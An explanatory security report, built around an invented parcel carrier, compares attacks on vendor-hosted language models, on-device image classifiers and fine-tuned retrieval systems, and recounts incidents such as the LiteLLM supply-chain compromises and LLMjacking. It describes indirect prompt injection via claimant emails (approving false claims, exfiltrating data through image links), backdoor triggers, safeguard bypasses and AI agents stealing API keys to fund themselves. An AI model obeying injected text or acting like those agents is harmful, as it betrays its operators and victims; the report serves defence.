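# Security risks of three kinds of AI system: language models behind a vendor's API, image recognition on devices, and fine-tuned models with retrieval

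## The three architectures and who controls each part

An AI model has two parts: a structure that turns an input into an output, and weights, a large set of learned numbers that determine what the output will be. Organisations usually put a model inside a larger system that includes an application in front of it, data, passwords, a server or device, and other software that acts on the output. The architecture of an AI system is how it is built and deployed: where the model runs, who trained it and what it connects to.

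Three common architectures differ on all of these points. A company can send text to a generative model, one that produces text or other content, which a vendor runs and offers through an application programming interface (API). It can install cameras or other devices that run a predictive model locally, typically one that sorts images into categories. Or it can train an existing language model further on company data and have the model answer from documents that a search retrieves.

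Each choice changes the threat surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can influence the system or take something from it. It also changes which controls (technical or organisational measures that make an attack less likely or less harmful) the company can apply itself. *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND, claims that two systems with similar capabilities can attract different attacks and need different safeguards because they are built differently. RAND lists places where high-risk systems tend to fail, including the data that feeds the model, the accounts that give access to it, the hosting environment and the handling of outputs. It says most real-world failures occur in the "glue code" that joins the parts, but gives no figures.

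### An invented parcel carrier

The comparison is easier to follow with one company in view. The parcel carrier described here is invented, and it runs three AI systems.

System A is a customer assistant on the carrier's website. It answers questions about deliveries, using a language model that a vendor hosts.

System B is a set of internet-connected cameras at the depot gates. Each camera runs a model that recognises the carrier's own vans, and the gate opens when one appears. The camera manufacturer trained the model, partly on photographs that the carrier supplied.

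System C helps claims staff with lost and damaged parcels. The carrier downloaded an open-weight language model, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights, and fine-tuned it by training it further on the carrier's past claims. The model runs on the carrier's servers. Before the model answers, the system searches the carrier's contracts and claimants' emails.

### From the application to the vendor and back

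A customer asks system A where a parcel is. The carrier's application looks up the tracking record and assembles a prompt, the full text the model will receive. The prompt contains the carrier's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tracking record and the customer's question. The application attaches an API key, a secret string that identifies the carrier's account, and sends everything to the vendor over an encrypted connection. Some companies route this traffic through a gateway, which is software that holds the keys and passes requests to one or more vendors. The vendor's servers check the key, run the model and return text, which the application shows to the customer.

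*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences for language-model systems, distinguishes chatbots from integrated applications. A chatbot's user fully controls what the model receives, while an integrated application writes the query itself and processes the answer before anybody reads it. System A is somewhere between the two, because the carrier's software can check text in both directions but the customer's own words are still part of the prompt.

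Encryption protects the request only in transit. OWASP, which publishes open guidance on software security, points out in its *AI Security Overview* that a hosted model needs its input in readable form, so the carrier's data exists unencrypted on somebody else's machines. A vendor's promise of a "private instance" may refer to the API and not to the model behind it. OWASP adds, however, that the vendor may well protect its environment better than the customer could protect its own. Many customers usually share the same model, and Moia and colleagues warn that sharing can leak one user's data to another unless the operator keeps their contexts separate.

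### From the lens to the gate

In system B, no data needs to leave the depot. When a van drives up, the camera captures an image and runs the model on its own processor. The model computes a score for each of its categories. If the score for "our van" passes a threshold, the camera signals the gate controller to open the gate. The internet connection is for other purposes, such as software updates and remote viewing, but it also gives an attacker a way in that doesn't involve the image.

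The depot gate camera's input is whatever is in front of the lens, which the carrier doesn't choose, and no vendor sees the request. OWASP uses almost the same device, an AI camera that opens a door, as its example of a "mildly" agentic system, one whose output triggers an action without a person approving it each time. A wrong label at the gate can therefore let a stranger in.

### From the question to the documents to the answer

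System C uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a request and puts them into the model's input. OWASP divides the process into five stages:

1. Ingestion: the system collects source documents, here contracts and emails.
2. Indexing: software cuts the documents into passages, or chunks, and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It stores these in a database.
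3. Retrieval: when a question arrives, the system fetches the chunks that match it best.
4. Augmentation: the system inserts those chunks into the prompt.
5. Generation: the model writes an answer from the enlarged prompt.

Ingestion and indexing happen before anyone asks a question. When a claims handler asks, for example, whether the carrier owes compensation for a wet parcel, the software turns the question into an embedding and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a stored vector *d*: *q · d* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖). A value near 1 means that the vectors point in nearly the same direction, which the system treats as a sign of similar meaning. The software adds the text of the closest matches, perhaps a liability clause and two emails, to the prompt with the question, and the fine-tuned model answers.

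The measure compares meaning and doesn't account for whether a passage is true or its author is honest. An email that a claimant wrote to match the search can score as well as a contract.

System C uses both fine-tuning and retrieval, so it has the security risks of both. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and Moia and colleagues describe it as one of two ways to give a model specialised knowledge. Retrieval supplies the knowledge with each request and leaves the weights unchanged, so the carrier can replace an old contract without retraining the model.

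OWASP gives three reasons why retrieval changes the security risks. First, the handler sees only the question, while the model's input also contains whatever the search selected. OWASP describes this as a second, mostly invisible input channel. Second, the document collection needs its own protection, and it is often larger, less carefully curated and more frequently updated than training data. Third, the database of chunks rarely enforces the original files' access rights, so a handler may get an answer drawn from a contract that he or she has no permission to open.

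The number of stages is a convention. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts six, because it starts with the external sources, merges ingestion with indexing and adds a final stage for delivering and correcting the response. It groups the attacks under four surfaces: poisoning before retrieval, manipulation during retrieval, exploitation of the assembled context, and theft of the knowledge itself. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) is more detailed, with eight attack surfaces and 38 attacks. OWASP's five stages are enough to locate a problem in system C.

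### Who controls what

OWASP advises organisations to list the parts of a system and assign an owner or supplier to each. The table does this for the carrier. Its entries for systems A and C follow OWASP's division of responsibility between suppliers and customers. The camera entries extend the same reasoning to devices, which OWASP covers only briefly.

| Layer | A: model behind a vendor's API | B: model on a camera | C: fine-tuned model with retrieval |
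|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Vendor | Manufacturer, with some photographs from the carrier | Original developer for the base model; carrier for the past claims |
| Weights | Vendor; the carrier never holds a copy | Manufacturer supplies them; every camera contains a copy | Carrier holds the fine-tuned weights; the base weights are public |
| Serving hardware | Vendor | Carrier, inside each camera | Carrier |
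| Prompts | Carrier writes the instructions; customers write the questions | No text prompt; the input is the scene at the gate | Carrier writes the instructions; staff write the questions; retrieved text fills the rest |
| Documents | Carrier, for the tracking records it adds | None | Carrier runs the store; claimants write part of its contents |
| Credentials | Vendor issues the API key; carrier keeps it safe | Carrier sets device and gate passwords; manufacturer secures its update service | Carrier, for staff accounts, the document store and the mail system |
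| Outputs | Vendor may filter them; carrier decides what to do with them | Carrier connects them to the gate | Carrier |
| Physical device | Vendor guards its data centre | Carrier owns the camera, but people outside the depot can reach it | Carrier guards its server room |

In several rows, someone other than a part's owner can influence it. The carrier owns system C's document store outright, but anyone who files a claim can add text to it. The carrier also owns the cameras, which are mounted where a passer-by with a ladder could steal one. In system A the carrier owns very little of the machinery, but it is responsible for protecting its API key, and security at the vendor's data centre does not help if an employee accidentally publishes the key.

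### OWASP's three delivery models

OWASP sorts AI products by how an organisation obtains the model, and the duties grow from one arrangement to the next.

With a hosted model or AI service, such as System A, the supplier operates the model and the servers. The customer is responsible for its application, prompts, retrieved data, user identities, output handling, monitoring and any permissions it gives the model to use tools.

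An organisation that runs an externally sourced model is also responsible for choosing the model, checking that the file is genuine, securing and patching the installation, isolating it from other systems and providing enough computing capacity. System B only partly fits this description, because the carrier runs the cameras but depends on the manufacturer for the model and its updates, and may have no practical way to inspect either.

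An organization that trains or adapts a model also controls the training data, the training pipeline, the evaluation, the resulting weights and the decision to release them. This applies to system C, but its base model is still a supply-chain concern, like any model obtained from outside.

Fine-tuning a vendor-hosted model doesn't fit neatly into any of the three architectures. Suppose the carrier sent its vendor a thousand past conversations to adapt system A's model. As in system C, the carrier would be responsible for the quality and confidentiality of those conversations and for deciding whether the adapted model was good enough to use. But the vendor would run the training, store the new weights and serve the model. If the adapted model misbehaved, the carrier could change the examples and order another run, but it could not inspect the weights. OWASP therefore places this arrangement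 between using a hosted model and training one's own, with responsibilities that both sides share. The two sides would divide those responsibilities in their contract.

Real products mix these arrangements, and OWASP recommends recording responsibilities for each component instead of labeling the whole product. For example, System C could easily use a vendor's service to compute its embeddings. Every contract and email would then pass through that vendor during indexing, even though the carrier runs the language model on its own premises.

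### The classes of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a taxonomy of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. It treats predictive and generative systems separately and classifies attacks by the attacker's aims, capabilities and knowledge. It leaves conventional break-ins, such as attacks on the platform underneath a model, to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. It therefore doesn't cover the theft of system A's API key, which the carrier still has to worry about.

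Evasion means altering an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and it may look normal to a person. Researchers have made models misread stop signs as speed-limit signs this way. At the depot, someone might put a printed pattern on an unknown van so that system B labels it as one of the carrier's.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. In data poisoning the attacker plants or changes training examples, while in model poisoning the attacker alters the model's parameters directly. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears, such as a small square of white pixels in the corner of an image. OWASP also uses "poisoning" for planting false text in a RAG system's document store. No weights change in that case, and Vassilev and colleagues classify the attack as indirect prompt injection.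 The carrier can delete a bad document in a minute, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining.

Privacy attacks extract restricted information from a system. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data, which can reveal a person's diagnosis if, for example, the data came from patients with a rare disease. Other attacks reconstruct training records or infer general properties of the training set. Generative models can also leak text from their prompts, so system C could expose the retrieved contracts as well as the claims used for fine-tuning.

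NIST's taxonomy also classes model extraction as a privacy attack, because it uses "privacy" for what conventional security calls confidentiality. The attacker wants details of the model's structure or weights, and typically sends many queries and studies the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that exact extraction of a model is impossible and that attackers aim instead for an imitation that performs about as well. They also cite an attack that recovered one layer of a commercial language model, up to certain symmetries, through its public interface, so part of a model can be extracted even though the whole can't be copied exactly. On System B, an attacker can use the cruder method of taking the model file out of the camera, which OWASP lists separately as a direct leak of the running model.

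Attackers often extract a model to prepare for another attack. With a copy, or a surrogate model that imitates the target, they can test evasion attempts in private until one works. The taxonomy classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, a black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and read outputs, and a gray-box attacker knows something in between. Outsiders have black-box access to system A. A stolen camera could give them close to white-box access to system B. For system C, they have gray-box knowledge from the first day if they can work out which public model the carrier started from.

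Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. The application designer's instructions sit next to text from less trusted people, and nothing in the format reliably marks which to obey. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instructions, as a customer of system A could. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts them in a document, email or web page that the system will later read. A claimant could do this to system C without having an account on it, and the attack would harm the claims handler or the carrier. System B's classifier takes no instructions, so it isn't vulnerable to prompt injection.

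A supply-chain attack reaches a system through a dataset, software library, plugin or ready-made model that its owner obtained from others. All three of the carrier's systems depend on suppliers, but they differ in what the carrier can check. It can scan the files behind system C and test the base model before using it, though backdoors in model weights remain hard to find. For system A, it has to rely on the vendor's assurances.

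Resource exhaustion is OWASP's term for using a model so heavily that it becomes unavailable or very expensive. The nearest equivalents in NIST's taxonomy are energy-latency attacks, in which chosen inputs make a model use far more time and power than usual, and injected prompts that require a language model to complete a long task before answering. If the vendor charges by use, the carrier could first notice an attack on system A from its bill.

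### Risk

To decide which attacks to spend money defending against, the carrier needs to know the risk of each, which combines its likelihood and its impact. An organisation with good numbers for both could multiply them to get an expected loss. More commonly, according to OWASP, organisations place each risk on a grid of likelihood and severity and start with those that rate high on both.

The likelihood of an attack depends on people as much as on technology. The factors OWASP lists include the attacker's access, budget and motive, the number of potential attackers, the chance of getting caught and the record of past incidents. OWASP gives the example of a model that diagnoses skin disease from a photograph. Evasion is technically possible, but a patient normally has no reason to want a wrong diagnosis. A patient might have a reason if, for example, they could claim compensation from a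 restaurant by faking a rash. A thief outside a parcel depot has an obvious motive for deceiving system B, and many more people could try this than could get access to the carrier's training data.

Impact depends on what the system can do once an attack succeeds. OWASP gives the example of a language model that reads untrusted text, where the owner's only concern is a leak of company data. If the system has no way to send data to an attacker, OWASP considers the injection threat theoretical and sees no need to treat it. For system C, that argument would hold only if the assistant cannot send email and its answers cannot carry data out another way, such as through a link to an image on the attacker's server. The argument also doesn't cover an injected instruction to approve a false claim, which needs no outgoing channel.

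OWASP turns these considerations into questions for selecting threats, but neither it nor NIST sets a level of risk that every organisation should accept. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend one because they think it depends too heavily on the application.

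## Stolen API keys and compromised gateways

System A's API key is a bearer credential, which means that anyone who holds it can use it. The vendor charges the key's account and normally doesn't check which company or computer sent the request. A thief needs only a copy of the key, so the carrier still has its own and nothing visibly goes missing. A person who logs in with a password can add a second check, such as a code on a phone, but software that calls a model thousands of times a day has nobody present to type one.

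Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises cases investigated by Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant. One group collected keys from public code on GitHub and tested each with a request too small to set off an alert. More often, the attackers began with a stolen cloud credential, which can give access to much more than a model. In one break-in, the attacker then searched the victim's data warehouse for passwords and sensitive columns. A key that only permits calls to a model exposes less data, although some vendors store files and past conversations under the account.

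### What a gateway holds

With a gateway, each application needs only a key to the gateway, which improves security because fewer people and programs hold the vendors' keys. But the gateway holds all of those keys, and every prompt and answer passes through it in readable form. If the carrier's gateway serves both system A and the carrier's programmers, an intruder in the gateway could read customers' questions and the carrier's source code, and run up bills with every vendor.

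Keys can leak from a gateway without a break-in. In March 2026 LiteLLM, which makes a widely used open-source gateway of the same name, reported a bug that could write API keys in plain text into spending logs and monitoring records. Staff allowed to view those records, but not the keys, could then read the keys too. LiteLLM later fixed a flaw that left the gateway's database open to SQL injection through the code that checks whether a caller's key is valid.

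The security company Wiz ran decoy AI services for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and similar software, including attempts to extract credentials from running systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The best-documented gateway incident, the compromise of LiteLLM, began with Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. On 19 March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a tampered version of Trivy. LiteLLM's build pipeline, the system that tests and publishes new versions, installed Trivy automatically. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the scanner could read the pipeline's secrets, including the tokens for publishing LiteLLM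 on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which Python programmers download software.

On 24 March the attackers used those tokens to upload two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. The Trivy route is probable but not proven. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the company believes this was the route, and Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* notes that nobody outside the company has confirmed which machine or download was involved.

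The malware searched each computer for cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys administrators use to log in to servers, and environment variables, the settings where programs commonly keep API keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. Where it could, it also copied itself across a company's cluster of servers and left a backdoor.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains how this kind of attack spreads. When the malware infects a package publisher's machine, it steals their publishing tokens. The attackers use the tokens to poison that publisher's packages, which infect other publishers and expose more tokens. Datadog Security Labs traced the campaign through Trivy, the JavaScript registry npm and the security company Checkmarx to LiteLLM. Three days later it reached telnyx, a telephony package.

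A bug in the attackers' malware exposed the LiteLLM releases. The malware kept launching copies of itself, which crashed an engineer's machine at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools. The engineer had not chosen to install LiteLLM. A code editor plugin depended on it and had fetched the newest version, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch was the first to report the release to PyPI. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide on Mozilla.ai's blog, argues that the theft might have gone on for days or weeks without the bug.

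LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, and that it received the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure deserves more trust, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and is unlikely to have done so before receiving a report.

In that time PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally gets around 1,700 installations a minute. PyPI concluded that between 40 and 50 per cent of installations were "unpinned", meaning they took whatever version was newest. The download count may overstate the number of victims, since an automated build may fetch the same package many times a day.

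Anyone who installed LiteLLM without a fixed version during those hours may have lost credentials, including people who got it through another package, as the FutureSearch engineer did. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the gateway and everything it needs, were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its components. Much of the damage was therefore on machines that build and test software. In August the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data and linked 118,829 dumps from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. A second company, CloudSEK, counted a similar number of exposed organisations in its own dataset and stressed that these were not confirmed breaches. The archive also contains keys with no clue to their owner, so some companies may not know that their keys are in it.

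### A second compromise in October

After March, LiteLLM began signing its container images, moved releases to a private repository and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish, according to *LiteLLM*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator. On 21 October 2026 attackers still published a malicious version, and this time LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed it.

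LiteLLM's root-cause analysis, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), traces the attack to a leaked key. In May, LiteLLM accidentally put the master key to an experimental service into a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. In October, an attacker used it to reach a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, and from there obtained two engineers' tokens. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed its laptop rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker triggered the release with one token and approved it with another. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) had reported that the tokens came from the logs of an exposed server, an explanation that this analysis replaces.

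The October version stayed on PyPI for less than two hours and had about 49,000 downloads. It was worse for gateway operators than the March versions because the attackers also replaced the container images, which had been safe in March, and because the malware queried the gateway's database for the vendor keys stored there. Within about four and a half hours, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run.

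### From a stolen key to a bill

When attackers run AI models on a victim's account, security companies call it LLMjacking. Mandiant handled several cases in finance, retail, technology and transport in 2026. Charges passed $100,000 in a single day at some organisations, and in the worst cases they reached $1 million before the attackers lost access.

Vendors charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, with one price for the text a model reads and a higher price for the text it writes. The bill for *N* successful requests is

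*N* × (*t*_in × *p*_in + *t*_out × *p*_out),

where *t* is the number of tokens in each request and *p* the price of one token.

Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz traced a stolen key that was used for about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. Some 90 per cent of them succeeded, or about 720,000 requests. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a short exchange of the kind system A handles, with 2,000 tokens in and 400 out, costs 2 cents, so the bill would be $14,400. If the thief's customers instead used the key for programming, with 100,000 tokens in and 2,000 out, each request would cost 55 cents and the bill would be $396,000.

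The charge per call varies just as widely in reported cases. Wiz estimated the usage on that key and one other at over $100,000 in list prices, or roughly 6 cents per successful call. In one of the Google cases, a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, close to $2 per call. Capping the number of requests is therefore a poor way to limit the damage, and the cap has to apply to tokens or money instead.

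Resource exhaustion can happen without theft. In July 2026 a faulty update to the LiteLLM gateway interfered with prompt caching, a discount that vendors give when successive requests begin with the same text. LiteLLM says the affected teams' daily spending rose two to three times for the same work. Every request still returned a correct answer, so the only signs were the rate of cache misses and the bill.

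### Resale and abuse in the customer's name

Many thieves sell the access they steal instead of using it. Google's researchers describe one group that breaks in and another that runs a service pooling the stolen keys and selling subscriptions. One such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for access that would legitimately cost $100 to $250. Buyers' prompts pass through the reseller's servers, where the reseller could read them, so anyone who uses such a service for company work without knowing the keys are stolen risks leaking company data.

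Microsoft sued an earlier operation of this kind, a network it calls Storm-2139. The network collected exposed customer credentials, used them to get into accounts for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, and resold the access. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that the group altered the services' capabilities and gave its buyers instructions for making harmful content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. The *Storm-2139* entry in Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and criminal groups, adds that the group took credentials from American companies and used its own software to get around Microsoft's safeguards.

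Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and later named four. Microsoft has an interest in the case, but its account shows a harm that a spending figure would not measure. The requests for images appeared to the vendor to come from the customer whose key had leaked.

A 2024 experiment by the security company Permiso suggests what such buyers ask for. Permiso deliberately leaked a key to its own Amazon account and recorded how it was used. Attackers tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began only after about 40 days, when they sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Most were sexual role-play, and a small share involved child sexual abuse, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. If the carrier's key were used this way, the vendor might suspend the carrier's account, and system A would stop answering customers while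 the carrier explained what had happened.

### How common leaks and attacks are

There is no good estimate of how many stolen AI keys criminals hold. Several companies have measured parts of the problem, and most of them sell security products.

Wiz searched GitHub for secrets belonging to the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms. The search covered current code, old revisions, deleted copies and employees' personal repositories. In November 2025 Wiz reported verified leaks at 65 per cent of the firms that had a GitHub presence, according to Particle.news' *Wiz Finds Verified Secret Leaks at 65% of Leading Private AI Firms*. Some of the leaked keys could have given access to private models or training data. The sample is small and made up of AI developers, so the percentage is weak evidence about parcel carriers.

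Between December 2025 and January 2026, decoys run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 sessions of attempted attacks on exposed AI services, an average of 972 a day. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* (2026) reports that Pillar linked the campaign to a marketplace selling access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price. By the end of January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate group that was looking for ways into internal systems, so the total overstates the number of attempts to gain access to models.

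In the most recent count, Wiz listed 14 platforms that host other people's AI applications and reported security incidents between October and early November 2026. In several cases, attackers targeted the environment variables where customers had stored their keys. Wiz found no common vulnerability and not enough evidence to blame a single group.

Automation has made the search easier. Amazon reported a campaign, active from 3 October to 5 November 2026, in which AI agents looked for exposed gateways, stole their keys and used them to pay for the model that ran the agents. The campaign's records listed hundreds of targets, though Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* notes that the attackers did not necessarily breach all of them.

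### Controls and what gets past them

The simplest way to steal a key is to copy it out of a web page or phone app, and the carrier prevents this by keeping the key on its own server. That doesn't protect against malware on the server or a breach at a hosting platform. It also doesn't stop people from misusing the assistant directly. Google's researchers mention customer-support chatbots that strangers had talked into writing code, which costs the company money even though no key is stolen. Limiting the number and length of each customer's questions reduces this misuse.

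Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a copy. Thieves first tested the two keys that Wiz traced within 30 minutes, when a one-hour token would still have worked, but the heavy traffic began on the fourth day for one key and after seven days for the other, when such a token would have expired. However, a thief who stays on the carrier's server can keep collecting new tokens. Okta, which sells identity software, offers tokens bound to a second secret on the client's machine, so a copied token fails elsewhere. The carrier can use these only where the vendor accepts them. Where it doesn't, somebody has to revoke exposed keys by hand and confirm that they no longer work.

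PyPI recommends using a lock file to protect against poisoned packages. A lock file fixes the exact version of every component and records its hash, a fingerprint computed from the component's contents. An automatic build then rejects anything that doesn't match. This would have protected the carrier in March and October unless it had updated the lock file while the poisoned LiteLLM releases were available. PyPI removed both sets of releases within three hours, so a cooldown, which refuses any release less than, say, three days old, would have covered that case.

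A cooldown on Python packages doesn't cover container images, and it also delays urgent repairs, such as the one for LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw. PyPI therefore advises pairing it with a vulnerability scanner, but the attackers probably got in through a scanner in March, so the carrier should pin the scanner's version too. A genuine signature doesn't prove that a file is safe. The October release had one because LiteLLM's own pipeline had produced the file. The Mozilla.ai guide overstated the protection from "trusted publishing", which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with temporary ones, when it claimed that this eliminates this route of attack entirely. Trusted publishing removes the token that the attackers probably stole in March, but LiteLLM had adopted it by October and the attackers took over the pipeline instead.

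Spending caps limit the bill after a key is stolen. Suppose system A normally handles 10,000 questions a day at 2 cents each, or $200, and the carrier sets a daily cap of $400. A thief sending short requests at the rate in Wiz's first case would spend about $480 an hour and reach the cap in 50 minutes. The assistant would then stop answering real customers, so the theft would cause an outage instead of a large bill. The carrier also has to set the cap with the vendor, because a thief with the vendor's key can bypass the gateway and any cap set there. No cap prevents a leak or a few hundred abusive images.

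Usage alerts can catch misuse that stays under a cap, such as requests from an unfamiliar address or for a model that the carrier never uses. Thieves keep their first tests small to avoid setting off alerts, and in both of Wiz's cases the test was a single call from a home internet address. Once heavy use begins, how much an alert helps depends on how quickly somebody acts on it. The Google case cost the victim nearly $1 million in under eight hours, or about $125,000 for each hour of delay.

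## What the vendor exposes, keeps or withdraws

Even if the carrier keeps its API key safe, problems at the vendor can still harm it. One of the vendor's suppliers may leak data about the carrier's staff, or a court may order the vendor to keep conversations it had promised to delete. The model can also become unavailable, sometimes within hours. Customers of OpenAI and of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced all of these problems in 2025 and 2026.

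### The Mixpanel breach

In November 2025 OpenAI's customers learned that an intruder had stolen data about them from Mixpanel, an analytics company OpenAI had hired to measure how people used the website where API customers manage their accounts. The intruder did not enter OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel became aware of the intruder on 9 November and gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen dataset on 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day. All Things How's *OpenAI severs Mixpanel over breach that exposed API user data* reports that Mixpanel blamed phishing by text message.

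The stolen data could include an account holder's name, email address, approximate location, browser and operating system, the website they had come from, and user and organisation IDs. It did not include prompts, answers, usage records, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI first said the breach affected API users. In December it said the breach also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent help-centre tickets or logged in to the API website.

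For the carrier, such a dataset would cover the programmers who manage system A's account, not the customers who ask about parcels. Those programmers can create API keys. A fake account warning with the right name and organisation number would look convincing, and it could have arrived during the 16 days before OpenAI received the data. OpenAI warned customers about phishing and recommended a second login check, but saw no need to replace keys. It also stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers.

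The carrier had no say in the choice of Mixpanel, but it could have made the stolen record less useful by registering the account under a shared work address instead of a programmer's name.

### The order to keep deleted logs

OpenAI normally deletes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. In 2025, a federal court ordered it to preserve most customers' output logs, which it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in copyright lawsuits brought by The New York Times and other publishers.

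OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without a zero-data-retention agreement. Under such an agreement OpenAI never logs the prompts or answers, so it had nothing to preserve. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were also exempt, although OpenAI does store those conversations. The Enterprise exemption depended on the court, which said in May that the order excluded those customers but could have decided otherwise.

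*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving new logs for accounts linked to dozens of internet domains named by the publishers, who can ask for more domains to be added. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored data, which dates from April to September 2025.

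At 10,000 questions a day, system A would normally have about 300,000 exchanges in the vendor's logs. The duty ended 113 days after OpenAI's announcement of 5 June, and by then an account of that size would have accumulated more than 1.1 million. Nobody has reported a theft from this store, but an intruder who reached it would find months of conversations that customers believed OpenAI had deleted.

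### Fable 5 and Cursor

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, it received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for every customer. Customers therefore got no useful notice.

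The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work, because several weaker models could find the same flaws and all the models Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, and some were from other companies.

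The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduces. Access returned on 1 July through Anthropic's own services. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud were promised only that access would return as quickly as possible.

Few companies can have built much on a three-day-old model, and Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. The damage would have been greater if the order had covered a model that customers had relied on for a year.

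Customers got more notice in OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a popular AI programming tool. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and on 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts with it. The agreement with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, but refused to supply any new models during that period.

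The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, which keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds the newer Astra models.

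For three months, though, the tool's users had to plan for a loss they could not influence, because they had no part in the contract between OpenAI and Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) pointed out that developers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in the tool with their own API keys. A direct contract with the model's maker would therefore have protected them from this dispute, but not from an order like the one of 12 June.

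If a competitor of the vendor bought the carrier, a similar clause could end system A's contract. Before signing, the carrier should check the contract for such a clause, the minimum notice for withdrawing a model, and the vendor's duty to report breaches at its own suppliers.

### Leaks through a shared cache

Vendors can also reveal something about a customer's prompts while their servers are working as designed. One cause is prompt caching, whose effect on billing appeared in the LiteLLM incident in July. When a model reads a prompt, the server can store the intermediate results and reuse them if the next prompt begins with the same text, so the first word of the answer arrives sooner. If customers share the cache, one can infer from a fast answer that another recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

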